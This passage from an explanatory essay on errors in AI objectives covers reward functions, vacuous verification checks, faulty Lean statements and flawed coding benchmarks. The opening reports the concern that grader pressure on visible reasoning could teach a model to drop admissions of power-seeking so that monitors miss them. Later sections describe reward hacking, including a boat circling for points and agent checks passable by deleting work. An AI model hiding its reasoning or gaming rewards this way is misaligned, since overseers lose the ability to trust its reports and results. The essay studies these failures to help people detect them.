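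Redwood speculates that the error occurred because many groups were building training environments in parallel and nobody was responsible for checking all of them. This would better explain why the error persisted than why somebody made it. Commenters on the same post reported that the exposure also affected Opus 4.7, in 7.8% of episodes, and Opus 4.8 much less.

The exposure could have changed how the models behave where preference models saw the reasoning, since they could easily mark down a stated plan to cheat. By contrast, one commenter argued that it could hardly matter on tasks with checkable results, because the grader would look only at whether the model had finished the job. Anthropic doesn't know how far the error affected Mythos Preview. OpenAI found no easily measured difference in the scores when graders could see the reasoning, and its measure of how well monitors can follow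 a model's reasoning stayed fairly constant during the affected training. For GPT-5.4 Instant, OpenAI also repeated the training and found that measure unaffected.

Redwood Research judged that this evidence removed about 80% of the added concern. The remaining concern is about effects too rare to change an average noticeably. Suppose a model admits to seeking power in 1 of every 1,000 affected episodes, and the grader lowers its score only in those. The model could learn to leave out the admission while the rest of its reasoning stayed as readable as before. Redwood put the chance that something like this had happened at perhaps 3%. An auditor would have no way to notice the missing admission without knowing that the model used to make it.

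Outside observers had already drawn a wrong conclusion from the models' behaviour. In its post about Anthropic, Redwood congratulated OpenAI on apparently keeping its models' reasoning free of such pressure, citing how openly the models described their plans to misbehave. Its example was the older model o3, for which the observation may well have been right, but it did not hold for GPT-5.4.

### Checks that pass too easily

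Some slips make an objective far easier to satisfy than the writer intended, so unexpectedly easy success is evidence of the error. Engineers who verify computer chips have looked for such evidence for decades. They write each requirement in formal logic, and a program called a model checker determines whether the design meets it in every possible situation.

Suppose the requirement is that the chip eventually answers every request. The engineer mistypes the name of the request signal and refers to one that never switches on. The check then finds no requests, and so no unanswered ones, and the requirement passes. Engineers say that it passes vacuously. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) quotes a finding by Beer and colleagues that typically 20% of specifications pass vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design.

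Beer and colleagues call a requirement vacuous in one of its parts if replacing that part with any other formula makes no difference to whether the design satisfies the requirement. Here an engineer could replace "the chip eventually answers" with "the chip never answers" and the design would still pass. A program can check for this without knowing what the engineer wanted. Beer and colleagues added that a vacuous pass always indicates a real problem, but the problem may be in the design, the specification or the environment, so the test can't establish whether the cause was a slip.

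The same thing happens in checks on the work of AI agents. In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) found 47 checks in their own catalogue that could pass when the thing they were supposed to examine was absent. An agent could satisfy one of these by deleting its work. All 47 had shipped and passed review. One was meant to catch invented legal citations, but it built its search pattern from a list of known sources, so it never examined invented cases from sources not on the list.

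After repairing the checks, Bhardwaj and colleagues tested them on 209 deliberately ruined pieces of work. The checks accepted none, but the team had already used these tests to guide the repairs. When the team ruined the work in new ways, the checks accepted 23.3% of it.

### Theorems with the wrong statement

Verifiers in formal mathematics are about as reliable as verifiers can be. Mathematicians write a statement in a language such as Lean, and a small program checks every step of a proposed proof. But the program does not check whether the statement matches the original problem. If the person who translated the problem into Lean made a mistake, an AI can produce a valid proof of the wrong statement.

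*Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a public collection of problems in Lean that Google DeepMind maintains. The collection contains 7,559 statements, and contributors have fixed 291 that did not express the intended mathematics. The project sorts these errors by where they arose. In a translation error, the original text was accurate and explicit but the Lean version was not. In other cases, the original was accurate but left out details that mathematicians take for granted, or was itself wrong. At least 83% of the fixed errors arose in translation. Many of these were probably slips, although a translator who misunderstood a definition in Lean made a mistake rather than a slip.

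Contributors try to catch these errors with small test statements, such as an easy special case that any correct definition should satisfy. They also run automated provers over the whole collection. When people inspect the resulting proofs and disproofs, they mostly find faulty statements. The provers expose these faults because they use the literal wording of each statement and search for the easiest way to prove or disprove it.

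An instructive case is Erdős Problem 124, a question that the mathematician Paul Erdős left open. In November 2025, Aristotle, a system made by the company Harmonic, proved it in Lean. In Zulip Chat Archive's *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard immediately asked for someone to confirm that the statement was right, and noted how short the proof was. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, replied that Erdős really had posed the problem Aristotle solved. But Erdős had posed two versions, and Aristotle had solved the easier one, which came from two 1997 problem collections, rather than the harder one in the original 1996 paper.

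Bloom wondered whether Erdős had meant the harder version both times and miswritten it. He called this pure speculation and gave a reason to doubt it. Erdős and his co-authors did not mention the easy argument in 1996, which is weak evidence that they had overlooked it. Erdős died that year, so nobody can ask him. The short proof was a good reason to examine the statement, but it does not show whether Erdős made a slip or missed an easy solution.

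Ordinary mathematical prose has the same weakness. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, ran an AI agent on 700 Erdős problems that Bloom's site listed as open. Human experts reached a clear verdict on 200 of the promising answers. They found 63 technically correct, but only 13 of these addressed what Erdős had meant. Most of the other 50 came from ambiguous terms, because the researchers had not given the agent the site's conventions. Some came from copying errors or omissions, on the website or in Erdős's own writing.

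The agent's solution to Problem 75 was not suspiciously easy, because the problem as worded was non-trivial. The website had copied that wording accurately from a paper by Erdős, and Feng and colleagues learned that the paper's wording was itself flawed only after they consulted outside experts. When a slip turns one hard problem into another, a non-specialist sees nothing odd.

An easy proof is more suspicious when people had reason to think the problem was hard. Many of Erdős's problems are obscure and nobody has spent much time on them, so some are easy. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, picked 68 that seemed especially difficult and interesting. A five-line proof of one of those would be much stronger evidence of a faulty statement. The fact that an AI system solved a problem is, by itself, weaker evidence of a fault than it used to be, because AI systems now solve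 famous problems as they were meant. When a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture appeared in 2026, a formal proof confirmed it against a statement already in the DeepMind collection, so nobody could have adjusted the statement to suit the answer.

The proof checker that Adamczewski and Bloom use accepts only a proof of exactly the statement in their file, so an AI cannot change the question. Bloom himself compared each of the 18 machine-translated statements with the original problem. Such comparisons are easier for some subjects than others. According to *OEIS Open* (2026), statements about integer sequences are less likely to be faulty because their ingredients are simple, mainly whole numbers and elementary operations. In other subjects, a statement may depend on a long chain of definitions, and a slip in any of them can change the statement's meaning without changing its wording.

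### Slips in the text, in behaviour and in neither

Readers can detect a slip from the text alone when the text gives the same information twice. Redwood Research's review, for example, multiplies 1.5% by 0.1% and gets 0.00015 instead of 0.000015. The error is visible because the two factors appear next to the product, but it is harder to tell which number is the slip. The product would be right if the second factor were 1%, a figure that Redwood uses in a similar calculation in a footnote.

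When the text has no such overlap, behaviour may still reveal the slip. Suppose the cleaning robot's owner meant to subtract 1 for every item that leaves the bin but typed 0.9. Both penalties look sensible, but with 0.9 the loop of filling the bin and tipping it out is worth about 13.6 instead of 4.9, more than the 9.6 for cleaning up and stopping. A well-trained robot will tip out the bin, and the owner will find litter on the floor.

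Now suppose the owner typed 10 instead of 1. The robot still earns 9.6 for cleaning up and stopping, and the larger penalty gives it even less reason to tip out the bin, so it behaves as the owner intended. The Lean statement of Problem 124 contained a similarly harmless slip, an unintended extra assumption that Aristotle's proof never used. The robot's penalty could cause trouble later, though. If the owner's keys end up in the bin, the robot will not take them out because it would lose 10 points. Until then, nothing in the file or the robot's behavior reveals the error, and an auditor can find it only if the owner recorded the intended value of 1 somewhere else.

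## Lapses: something the writer meant to include is missing

A missing penalty is harder to find than a wrong one, because a wrong penalty leaves a number that a reviewer can question. If the owner forgets the penalty for tipping out the bin, every remaining line of the reward function is correct, and a reviewer who checks the lines one by one will approve them all. To find the omission, the reviewer has to compare the reward function with something else, such as a design note, a list of things the robot must not do, or evidence of what the robot did, like litter on the floor.

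### Why reviewers miss what isn't there

In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much harder it is for language models to find a missing entry than a wrong one. They gave models 240 answer keys, each meant to list the English words that can express a certain meaning. In one version of each key they added two wrong words, and in another they removed two right ones. Two mid-sized models caught 71% and 86% of the wrong words but restored only 10% and 15% of the missing ones. A larger model restored 38%, but it also proposed more than five unnecessary words per complete key.

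Whether two words are synonyms is a matter of opinion, so the researchers repeated the test with a task that has definite answers. GPT-5.1 saw a list of 15 words, a rule such as "contains a double letter", and an answer key that was supposed to include every word that fit. It caught 94% of the wrong entries and 64% of the omissions, but it also proposed removing words from 64% of the correct keys and adding words to 54% of them. Subtracting these false alarms leaves about 30 percentage points for wrong entries and 9 for omissions, and the 9 could be due to chance.

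The difference also has a logical explanation. Suppose a reviewer can judge perfectly whether any given word belongs in a key, and the key reads "large, big, huge". The complete list might be those three words, or it might also include "vast". The reviewer sees the same three correct words in both cases, and can find the omission only by thinking of "vast". A note that the key should have four words would show that one is missing, but not which one. Chen and colleagues point out that repeated review can therefore make a list worse in one direction, because each round removes wrong entries and leaves the gaps.

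Asking for a rule instead of a list helps. When the same models listed every word that fitted a rule, their accuracy ranged from 0.26 to 0.48, where 1 is perfect. When three of them instead wrote a short program to apply the rule, they scored at least 0.98. Models that reason before answering also do much better at listing. GPT-5.1's score rose from 0.67 to 0.98 with reasoning switched on. However, no short rule generates all the conditions that a good cleaning reward needs.

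### Checking against a second document

An auditor can use a description of the task to work out what the objective should contain. *OptArgus* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) does this for optimisation models, which are closely related to reward functions. An optimisation model states a quantity to maximise or minimise and the limits a solution must respect. Its auditing system reads a plain-English description of the problem, works out which elements the mathematics should contain, and looks for each of them in the mathematics and the code.

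They built the system because the usual check, comparing the model's answer with a known right answer, can miss omissions. Suppose a bakery's oven can bake 100 loaves a day and the model leaves this limit out. If the test case has orders for 60 loaves, the answer is the same with or without the limit. The error appears only when orders exceed 100 loaves and the model's answer is to bake them all. Similarly, Alice didn't notice that her reward lacked a penalty for lava because there was no lava where she developed it. Li and colleagues found that for some language models, up to 31% of the optimisation models that gave the right answer still contained an error of some kind.

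Their system often makes mistakes. It reported no errors in 85% of 484 correct models, compared with 48% for a single call to the same language model. When the researchers planted one error in each of 1,266 models, the system identified the exact type of error in its first finding 40% of the time. It also needs a complete description. If the bakery's manager never mentioned the oven, neither document contains the limit, so comparing them can't reveal that it is missing.

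### The flipped Lego block

The robot arm that flipped a red Lego block instead of stacking it seems to be a clear case of a missing condition, and Krakovna and colleagues describe it as one.

The original paper, *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (Popov, Heess and colleagues, 2017), describes the error differently. The team trained a simulated arm to pick up one brick and put it on another. The arm learned nothing when it was rewarded only for the finished stack, because random movements almost never produce one. So the team added smaller rewards for intermediate steps, including 0.125 for reaching the brick and 0.25 for grasping it, compared with 1 for the stack. The brick counted as grasped when it was at least 3 centimetres above the table, "which is only possible if the arm is holding the brick". While the team was still designing these rewards, the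 arm learned to flip the brick because of "a grasping reward calculated with the wrong reference point on the brick".

So the arm was exploiting the reward for grasping, and Popov and colleagues attribute this to the reward using the wrong point on the brick, not to a missing condition. The same fault can be described either way, depending on which repair the reader has in mind. Suppose the brick is 2 centimetres high and lies on the table, with its bottom face at height 0 and its centre at 1. Flipping it raises the bottom face to 2 but leaves the centre at 1. If the reward uses the height of the centre, flipping gains nothing and no further condition is needed. If it uses the height of the bottom face, it also needs a condition that the brick is the right way up.

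The three questions for the writer would settle the type of error:

- It was a slip if the writer meant to use the centre and typed the name of a different point.
- It was a lapse if the writer knew that the arm could flip the brick, meant to rule this out and forgot.
- It was a mistake if the writer never thought of flipping and expected the reward to work.

The paper contains two clues to the type of error, but neither is decisive. The arm's input included the orientation of both bricks, so the team could have written a condition about which way up the brick was, but this doesn't show that anyone had planned to. Popov and colleagues also remark that the height is "only possible" if the arm is holding the brick, which suggests a false belief, and therefore a mistake, if it describes the reward before they corrected the reference point. But they don't say which version they mean, and the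 remark may be true of the corrected one. The paper supports the conclusion that the reward measured height from the wrong point, but an auditor should leave the type of error open.

This error would have been hard to detect from the score. With the published values, an arm that holds the brick and an arm that has flipped it both earn 0.25 per step, or at most 37.5 over a 150-step episode. Anyone watching the arm would see the difference at once, because people know what grasping looks like.

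### Two audits of coding tests

In coding benchmarks, every task has tests as well as a written description. In SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark released in 2023, each task comes from a problem that developers reported and fixed on GitHub. The model sees the report and the code as it was before the fix, but not the tests that decide whether it has succeeded. An auditor can compare the report with the tests and look for requirements that appear in only one of them.

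OpenAI had already tried to remove such mismatches. For SWE-bench Verified, released in August 2024, three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second look at 138 of these, which its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they raised. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks:

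- In 35.5%, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution that the description didn't mention.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for functions that the description didn't ask for.
- The remaining 5.1% had other flaws.

That makes about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark, even if the other 362 tasks were all sound.

In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but the description doesn't include that name. A model that solves the problem but gives the function another name fails. Another task came from a code change that fixed three separate problems in a mathematical function. The description covers only one of them, but the tests check all three, so models often did what they were asked and still failed.

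These are omissions from the description, but they probably weren't lapses, because perhaps nobody forgot to write anything. The original developers wrote their tests to check their own change, and the people who built the benchmark later paired those tests with the text of a report. The more likely error was assuming that the tests and the report would cover the same requirements, which would count as a mistake.

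A missing requirement doesn't always make a model fail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't specify, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. An auditor who examined only the tasks that GPT-5.2 failed would have missed this one.

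OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited that too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit. An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts for all 731 public tasks, and flagged 286. AI agents then investigated each flagged task several times, with access to the code and the ability to run the tests, and a researcher made the final judgment. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, forming their own view before looking at the filter's analysis, and found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

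A commenter on *swe bench pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reported auditing the whole set and judging 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable because of ambiguities or overly narrow tests. OpenAI's estimate is higher, but it also includes tasks that were too easy to pass.

### Tests that are too lax

Checking the tasks that models fail is a good way to find tests that are too strict, but it misses tests that are too lax. Suppose that in a set of 100 tasks, ten have tests that reject correct work and ten have tests that accept unfinished work. A capable model will fail the first ten and pass the other ten, so an auditor who reads only the failures will find the strict tests but not the lax ones, and may wrongly conclude that the benchmark makes models look worse than they are.

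The audit of SWE-bench Verified selected its tasks in this way. The filter for SWE-Bench Pro could in principle flag lax tests, because it read the tests and the attempts as well as the results. The engineers and agents in the SWE-Bench Pro audit disagreed most about lax tests, which the engineers named as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks and the agents in only 4.1%. Neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the benchmark may contain more lax tests.

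In training, tests that are too lax are usually more dangerous than tests that are too strict because they reward bad work, as the robot's reward function did when the owner forgot the penalty. Tests that are too strict waste effort by withholding reward from good work. To find lax tests, an auditor has to read solutions that passed, or break good solutions on purpose and check whether the tests reject them.

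A solution known to be correct is an easy second reference for finding tests that are too strict. Chen and colleagues had models write tests for 164 programming problems, and these tests rejected between 58% and 92% of correct solutions. The researchers then ran each set of tests on one known correct solution and discarded the sets that rejected it. The remaining sets rejected 5% of correct solutions or less. This check would not have helped SWE-bench, because its tests came with the developers' own fix and already accept it. They can still reject a correct fix that someone wrote differently. Chen and colleagues saw a milder form of this problem. For one model's remaining tests, the share of correct solutions rejected rose from 1% to 6% when the solutions came from unrelated models.

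### Guide words

If omissions can be found only by comparing the text with a list of what it should contain, one remedy is to write the list in advance. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) argues that every coding benchmark should publish an audit trail that includes the hidden requirements its tests assume. Anyone who compiled that list for SWE-bench Verified would have had to include `get_annotation` and could then have seen that the description lacked it.

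Hospitals and airlines use checklists for the same purpose. *Medical physics practice guideline 4.b* recommends them for errors caused by distraction or limited memory, which it distinguishes from mistakes. A checklist that included the question "Can the robot undo its work and be rewarded again?" would have reminded the second owner of the forgotten penalty, but only if somebody had thought of the question beforehand.

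In the 1970s, engineers in the chemical industry developed a way to generate such questions, called a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. A team goes through a design part by part and applies a fixed set of guide words to each part. Haugen and Rausand, in *Risk Assessment*, describe the aim as finding every way the system could deviate from its intended function, together with the causes and hazards. The IEC publishes an international standard for the method, *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016). The table applies some of the guide words listed in *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) to the step "the robot moves an item from the floor to the bin", where the reward is 1 for each item binned.

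| Guide word | Question about the robot | Result under the written reward |
|---|---|---|
| No | What if it bins nothing? | No points, as intended |
| More | What if it bins the same item more than once? | 1 point every time |
| As well as | What if it also bins toys? | 1 point per toy |
| Part of | What if it picks up an item but drops it on the way? | No points, as intended |
| Reverse | What if items go from the bin to the floor? | No penalty |

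The words "more" and "reverse" both lead to the tipping loop. They would have helped both the owner who forgot the penalty and the one who never thought of it, whereas a checklist might not have helped both. Applied to the Lego brick's position, "reverse" suggests an upside-down brick. "Part of" fits the task with three fixes because the task's description contains only part of what the tests require.

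The team has to apply the words to the file itself. If the second owner's colleagues had discussed only the plan, they would have asked about "reverse", heard that it was penalized, and moved on without noticing that the line was missing from the code.

Guide words prompt questions but don't supply the knowledge needed to answer them. The 2016 work on human–robot interaction notes that there is no systematic way to adapt the words to a new field, so the result depends on the expertise of the people adapting them. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) adds that the existing words are unproven for machine learning and may miss some deviations. For example, a team might use "as well as" to ask what other ground the robot could meet besides dirt and grass, but somebody would still have to think of lava.

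Another approach starts from the harms to be prevented. *RL-STPA* (2026) adapts an established hazard analysis to reinforcement learning. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent, the hazards that could cause them and the constraints the system must satisfy. They then run experiments on the trained agent to find situations that lead to a loss, and retrain it. If Alice had listed "the robot is destroyed" as a loss, she might have written a constraint against entering ground that would damage it. That constraint would cover lava without naming it, although the robot would still need a way to recognise dangerous ground.

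### Deriving the reward from outcomes

*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) applies a similar idea to the whole reward function. The designer lists every objective of the task and asks why each one matters, repeating the question until the answers are fundamental. For a self-driving car, "avoid traffic" and "avoid construction" both matter because they save time. The designer then picks something measurable for each fundamental objective, such as trip time in seconds. The result is closer to a rule than a list, so it can cover cases the designer didn't think of. A designer who lists traffic and construction may forget closed bridges, but a reward for short trips covers those too.

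If the Lego arm's designer asked "Why should the brick be high?", the answer would be that the arm has to lift it to stack it. The designer would then reward the finished stack and have no need to define a grasp. This would have prevented the error whether it was a slip, a lapse or a mistake. However, Popov and colleagues had added the grasping reward because the arm learned nothing from the stack reward alone. Shi and Knox allow designers to add such hints when the agent isn't learning enough, so the same error could return. Popov and colleagues also found that the arm could learn from the stack reward without hints if each practice attempt started somewhere along the path of an arm that had already learned the task.

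The second step of the framework removes measurements that aren't needed. The designer draws a graph of which outcomes cause which others. An outcome is covered if the reward measures it directly or if all its causes in the graph are covered, and an algorithm finds the set of measurements that covers everything with the least effort. This can save a lot of work, but it relies on the graph being complete, because forgetting an arrow has the same effect as forgetting a penalty. Suppose the robot's owner draws a single arrow, from "items binned" to "clean floor". If counting items is easier than inspecting floors, the algorithm will reward items binned and drop the clean floor, which is the first owner's faulty reward again. If the owner also draws an arrow from "items tipped out" to "clean floor", the algorithm has to measure either the floor itself or both kinds of movement.

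In the last step, a person compares pairs of invented outcomes, such as a quick, expensive trip and a slow, cheap one, and the answers determine how much weight each measurement gets. These comparisons are unlikely to reveal an omission, because the invented trips are described only by the measurements already chosen. If those are time and price, the person doesn't see whether a car hit a cyclist.

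Shi and Knox prove that their algorithm finds the cheapest set of measurements, but they report no experiment with real designers. A useful experiment would give the framework to some designers but not others, and count the conditions each group leaves out.

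## Rule-based mistakes: a familiar recipe applied where it fails

Most people who write an objective start from something that worked before, such as the reward function from their last project, a game's existing score, or a habit of giving bigger numbers to better results. Rasmussen called this rule-based behaviour, and it can go wrong in two ways. The writer may misapply a good rule, using it in a situation where it doesn't work even though it works in most others. Or the rule may be bad and give poor results even in ordinary cases. The writer needs to learn the limits of a good rule, but should stop using a bad one.

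### A boat race with a misleading score

In many video games, a higher score means better play, so researchers can often use the score as the reward when training an agent. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a case where this failed, in a boat racing game called CoastRunners. Most people take the aim to be finishing quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and doesn't directly reward progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect finishing the race, and added the game to an internal benchmark for racing games.

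The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing each lap so that they had just reappeared. It scored 20% more than human players on average, even though it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track.

This looks like a good rule misapplied. A person who races round the course hits targets along the way, so the score is a reasonable measure of how well people play, unless a player can score more by abandoning the race. OpenAI recorded the assumption, but most entries on the public list of examples include no such record. If somebody had studied the course and wrongly concluded that circling wouldn't score more than racing, the mistake would be knowledge-based, but there is no sign in the account that anyone did.

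An auditor who saw only the scores would conclude that the agent plays better than people, but could correct that impression by watching a few seconds of video or counting finished races. Among other remedies, OpenAI suggested training on many similar games, so that the system could infer a common-sense reward in which finishing matters. But it recognized that this could fail too. If those games had only a small penalty for leaving the road, the agent itself might misapply a familiar rule, treating leaving the road as unimportant where the stakes were higher.

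### Grading each state

*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, by Booth, Knox and colleagues, describes a 2023 experiment in which 30 people with reinforcement-learning experience, mostly graduate students, each designed a reward function. Each had an hour and thought aloud while choosing the reward, the learning algorithm and its settings. They could train agents and watch the results before submitting their best version.

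The agent lived in a small grid with food in one corner, water in another and some walls between them. On each of 200 steps it could move, eat or drink. It was hungry unless it had just eaten, and it could eat only at the food and only when it wasn't thirsty. At every step it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and it then stayed thirsty until it drank at the water. The goal was to spend as many steps as possible not hungry.

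A reward function here consisted of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. A simple correct answer gave 1 whenever the agent wasn't hungry and 0 otherwise, and every available algorithm could learn from it. Yet 97% of the participants wrote a more elaborate function.

Booth and colleagues then worked out the best behaviour under each final reward function and checked whether it kept the agent as well fed as the simple reward would. 17% of the reward functions failed this test when the food and water were in adjacent corners, rising to 53% when they were in opposite corners, the hardest layout.

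Most participants (83%) chose rewards by ranking how good each state was, and this bad rule was the main cause of the mistakes. The rule fails because a learning algorithm adds up rewards over time, so a small reward that the agent can collect on every step may be worth more than a large one that is hard to reach. Only 30% of participants said anything that took this into account.

Participant P25 reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best, being both was worst, and not being thirsty was better than not being hungry. The table lists the resulting reward function, [-1.0, 0.3, -0.35, 1.0], next to the simple one.

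| State of the agent | P25's reward | Simple reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −1.0 | 0 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0.3 | 0 |
| Thirsty, not hungry | −0.35 | 1 |
| Neither | 1.0 | 1 |

As a ranking, P25's column makes sense. To see what it rewards, suppose the agent is at the water and the food is nine steps away, the longest distance in the smaller of the two grids. If the agent stays and drinks, it earns 0.3 per step, or about 0.18 on average if it can become thirsty between drinks. If it leaves for the food, the chance that it arrives without becoming thirsty is

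$0.9^9 \approx 0.39.$

Even a successful trip pays badly. The agent earns 0.3 on each of the nine steps to the food. It can then expect about nine steps at 1.0 before it becomes thirsty, one step at −0.35, and nine steps back to the water at −1.0 each. The total is

$2.7 + 9 - 0.35 - 9 = 2.35$

for 28 steps. Drinking for 28 steps earns 8.4, or about 5 on the lower estimate. The other 61% of trips are worse still, because the agent becomes thirsty on the way and has to turn back without eating. The best policy under P25's reward is therefore to stay at the water and drink indefinitely. Under the simple reward, drinking earns nothing, while a trip earns about 3.9 on average (a 39% chance of ten steps without hunger), so the agent goes to the food.

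P25 chose the numbers as if grading each state, but the agent receives them again at every step. Another participant, P23, warned that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would make the agent collect points at the water. Yet P23's own reward function, [-0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0], gives 0.5 for exactly that state. Booth and colleagues found that it worked with food and water in adjacent corners but not in opposite ones. By the same arithmetic, when the food and water are three steps apart, trips to the food earn over 0.6 per step on average, failures included. When they are nine steps apart, the trips earn less than 0.4, so the agent does better by staying at the water. A test with only adjacent corners would have missed the mistake, because the agent eats regularly in that layout.

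Most of these errors seem to be rule-based. Participants had to have passed a reinforcement-learning course, used the methods or done research on them, so they had probably all learned that the algorithm adds up rewards. They fell back on grading anyway, and earlier research had found the same short-sighted approach among untrained people giving feedback to a learning agent. Any participant who didn't know that rewards are added up made a knowledge-based mistake instead, but the four numbers alone aren't enough to distinguish the two.

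### Reward functions that stop working

Most participants improved their reward functions by trial and error. This can produce a recipe that works with only one algorithm or one group of settings. Booth and colleagues tested 5,196 reward functions for the same task with a discount factor of 0.99 and again with 0.8, and ranked them each time by how long the agents went without hunger. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07.

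Changing the algorithm had similar effects. With one reward function, agents that used DDQN spent about 139,000 training steps not hungry, averaged over 30 runs, while agents that used A2C averaged about 15,000. An engineer who copies a reward function from a successful project may therefore be copying one whose success depended on that project's algorithm. These experiments used one small grid world, so the effect may be weaker elsewhere, but the engineer could not detect it from the reward function alone.

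The recipe can also be outside the file that contains the reward. Some training code clips every reward to a fixed range, such as −1 to 1, which keeps learning stable when tasks have widely different scores. In *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox warns about doing this when the reward is 1 for reaching a destination and −1,000,000 for a collision. Clipping changes the collision reward to −1, but an auditor who reads only the reward function will think collisions are still heavily penalized.

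### Shaping and the cyclist who rode in circles

Reward shaping, which adds smaller rewards as hints, has familiar recipes, such as rewarding progress towards a goal. *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes an agent that had to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but didn't punish it for riding away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

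Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives a simplified numerical version. The bicycle moves along a row of positions. Every move loses 1 point, and reaching the goal earns 100. The designer adds a bonus of 3 for each move towards the goal. A move forward is then worth 2 and a move back −1, so every trip forward and back earns 1 point. Later points count in full in this example, so the cyclist can always earn more by putting off reaching the goal.

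Rewarding progress is a good rule if the designer also penalizes lost progress. Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded progress but didn't penalize losing it. Their description doesn't show whether they meant to include the penalty and forgot, which would be a lapse, or expected the reward to be enough, which would be a mistake.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which hints are safe. Safe hints are the kind the cleaning robot's owner used, where a move from state $s$ to $s'$ earns $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$. In the bicycle example, the potentials $\Phi$ along the row could be 0, 3, 6 and 9. With no discounting, a move forward earns a hint of 3 and a move back loses 3. A trip forward and back therefore loses 2 points, as it did before the designer added hints.

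To see why the best policy stays the same, let $Q(s,a)$ be the highest return the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$. If the final potential is zero, the hints cancel except for the potential of the first state:

$Q_{\text{shaped}}(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \Phi(s).$

The subtraction is the same for every action in a given state. If turning left was worth 10 and turning right 8, and the state has a potential of 3, the turns are now worth 7 and 5, so left is still better. Ng and colleagues also proved that any hints without this form change the best policy in at least one task.

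The formula is a good rule that people can misapply. They may forget to set the final potential to zero, as the robot's owner did. Knox notes that they often overlook the formula's other assumptions, such as that the agent learns a separate value for every state, which agents built on neural networks don't do. He advises designers to reward outcomes and leave out guidance on how to achieve them. For example, if the agent loses 1 point for every step until it reaches the goal, the return is minus the time taken, and a designer can check whether time is what they want to minimise.

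### Eight checks for reward functions

Rule-based mistakes recur because many people know the same rules, whereas typing errors can turn up anywhere and take too many forms to list. The boat in the lagoon, the cyclist and the cleaning robot that tips out its bin all earn points by going round a loop. An auditor who has seen one of these cases can check whether any other reward function lets an agent return to where it started with more points. Finding such a loop suggests a mistake but doesn't prove one, since some tasks, such as eating regularly, are supposed to repeat.

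Knox and colleagues, who reviewed the 19 publications on self-driving cars, turned such experience into eight checks. A reward function that fails any of the first four has a problem, and failing one of the others is a warning. The table gives the results where the researchers reported them.

| Check | What a person has to supply | Result for driving |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | A judgement about which terms measure outcomes and which are hints | 13 of 19 publications used hints |
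| Wrong order of preference | Two outcomes that people clearly rank | 7 of 9 ranked a crash above staying parked |
| Wrong attitude to risk | An acceptable rate of failure | All 9 accepted too many crashes |
| Loopholes the agent can learn | Someone who watches the agent and recognises bad behaviour | No catastrophic ones, but one car clung to the middle of the track |
| Missing attributes | A list of what matters, such as passenger comfort | No count |
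| Redundant attributes | An understanding of what each term measures | No count |
| Trial-and-error design | The designer's account of how they chose the reward | All 8 designers who gave one |
| Incomplete description | A careful reading of the publication | 9 of 10 |

Knox shows with a short sum how crashing can score higher than staying parked. A car that earns 1 point for each stretch of road and loses 1 for crashing finishes with 3 points if it crashes after the fourth stretch, while a parked car has 0. The designers probably thought the 1-point penalty was bad compared with 1 point for progress, without adding up the points for the whole trip. The researchers also checked how much risk the reward functions tolerated. Under even the strictest one, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as their estimate for a drunk teenager and still be rated acceptable.

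The hints in these reward functions included bonuses for keeping to the centre of the lane and penalties for changing lanes. These are decent rules of thumb, but the lane-change penalty would discourage a car from moving away from an erratic driver. Of the eight publications with hints that Knox and colleagues studied in detail, none separated the hints from the reward for the task itself or discussed whether they were safe.

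An auditor can make most of these checks with general knowledge about driving, without knowing what the writer intended. Trial-and-error design is an exception, though earlier versions of the file might reveal it. The checks find faults but don't establish what type of error caused them. A crash penalty of 1, for example, could be a rule-based mistake or a typing error for 1,000. But if the same fault appears in seven out of nine reward functions, a shared habit is a much better explanation than seven typing errors.

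Knox and colleagues suspect that catastrophic loopholes are absent because designers saw the worst behaviour during trial and error and adjusted the reward until it stopped. Such adjustments remove only the loopholes that the test agent found, so a different algorithm or a longer training run may find others.

### Ranking what the agent might do

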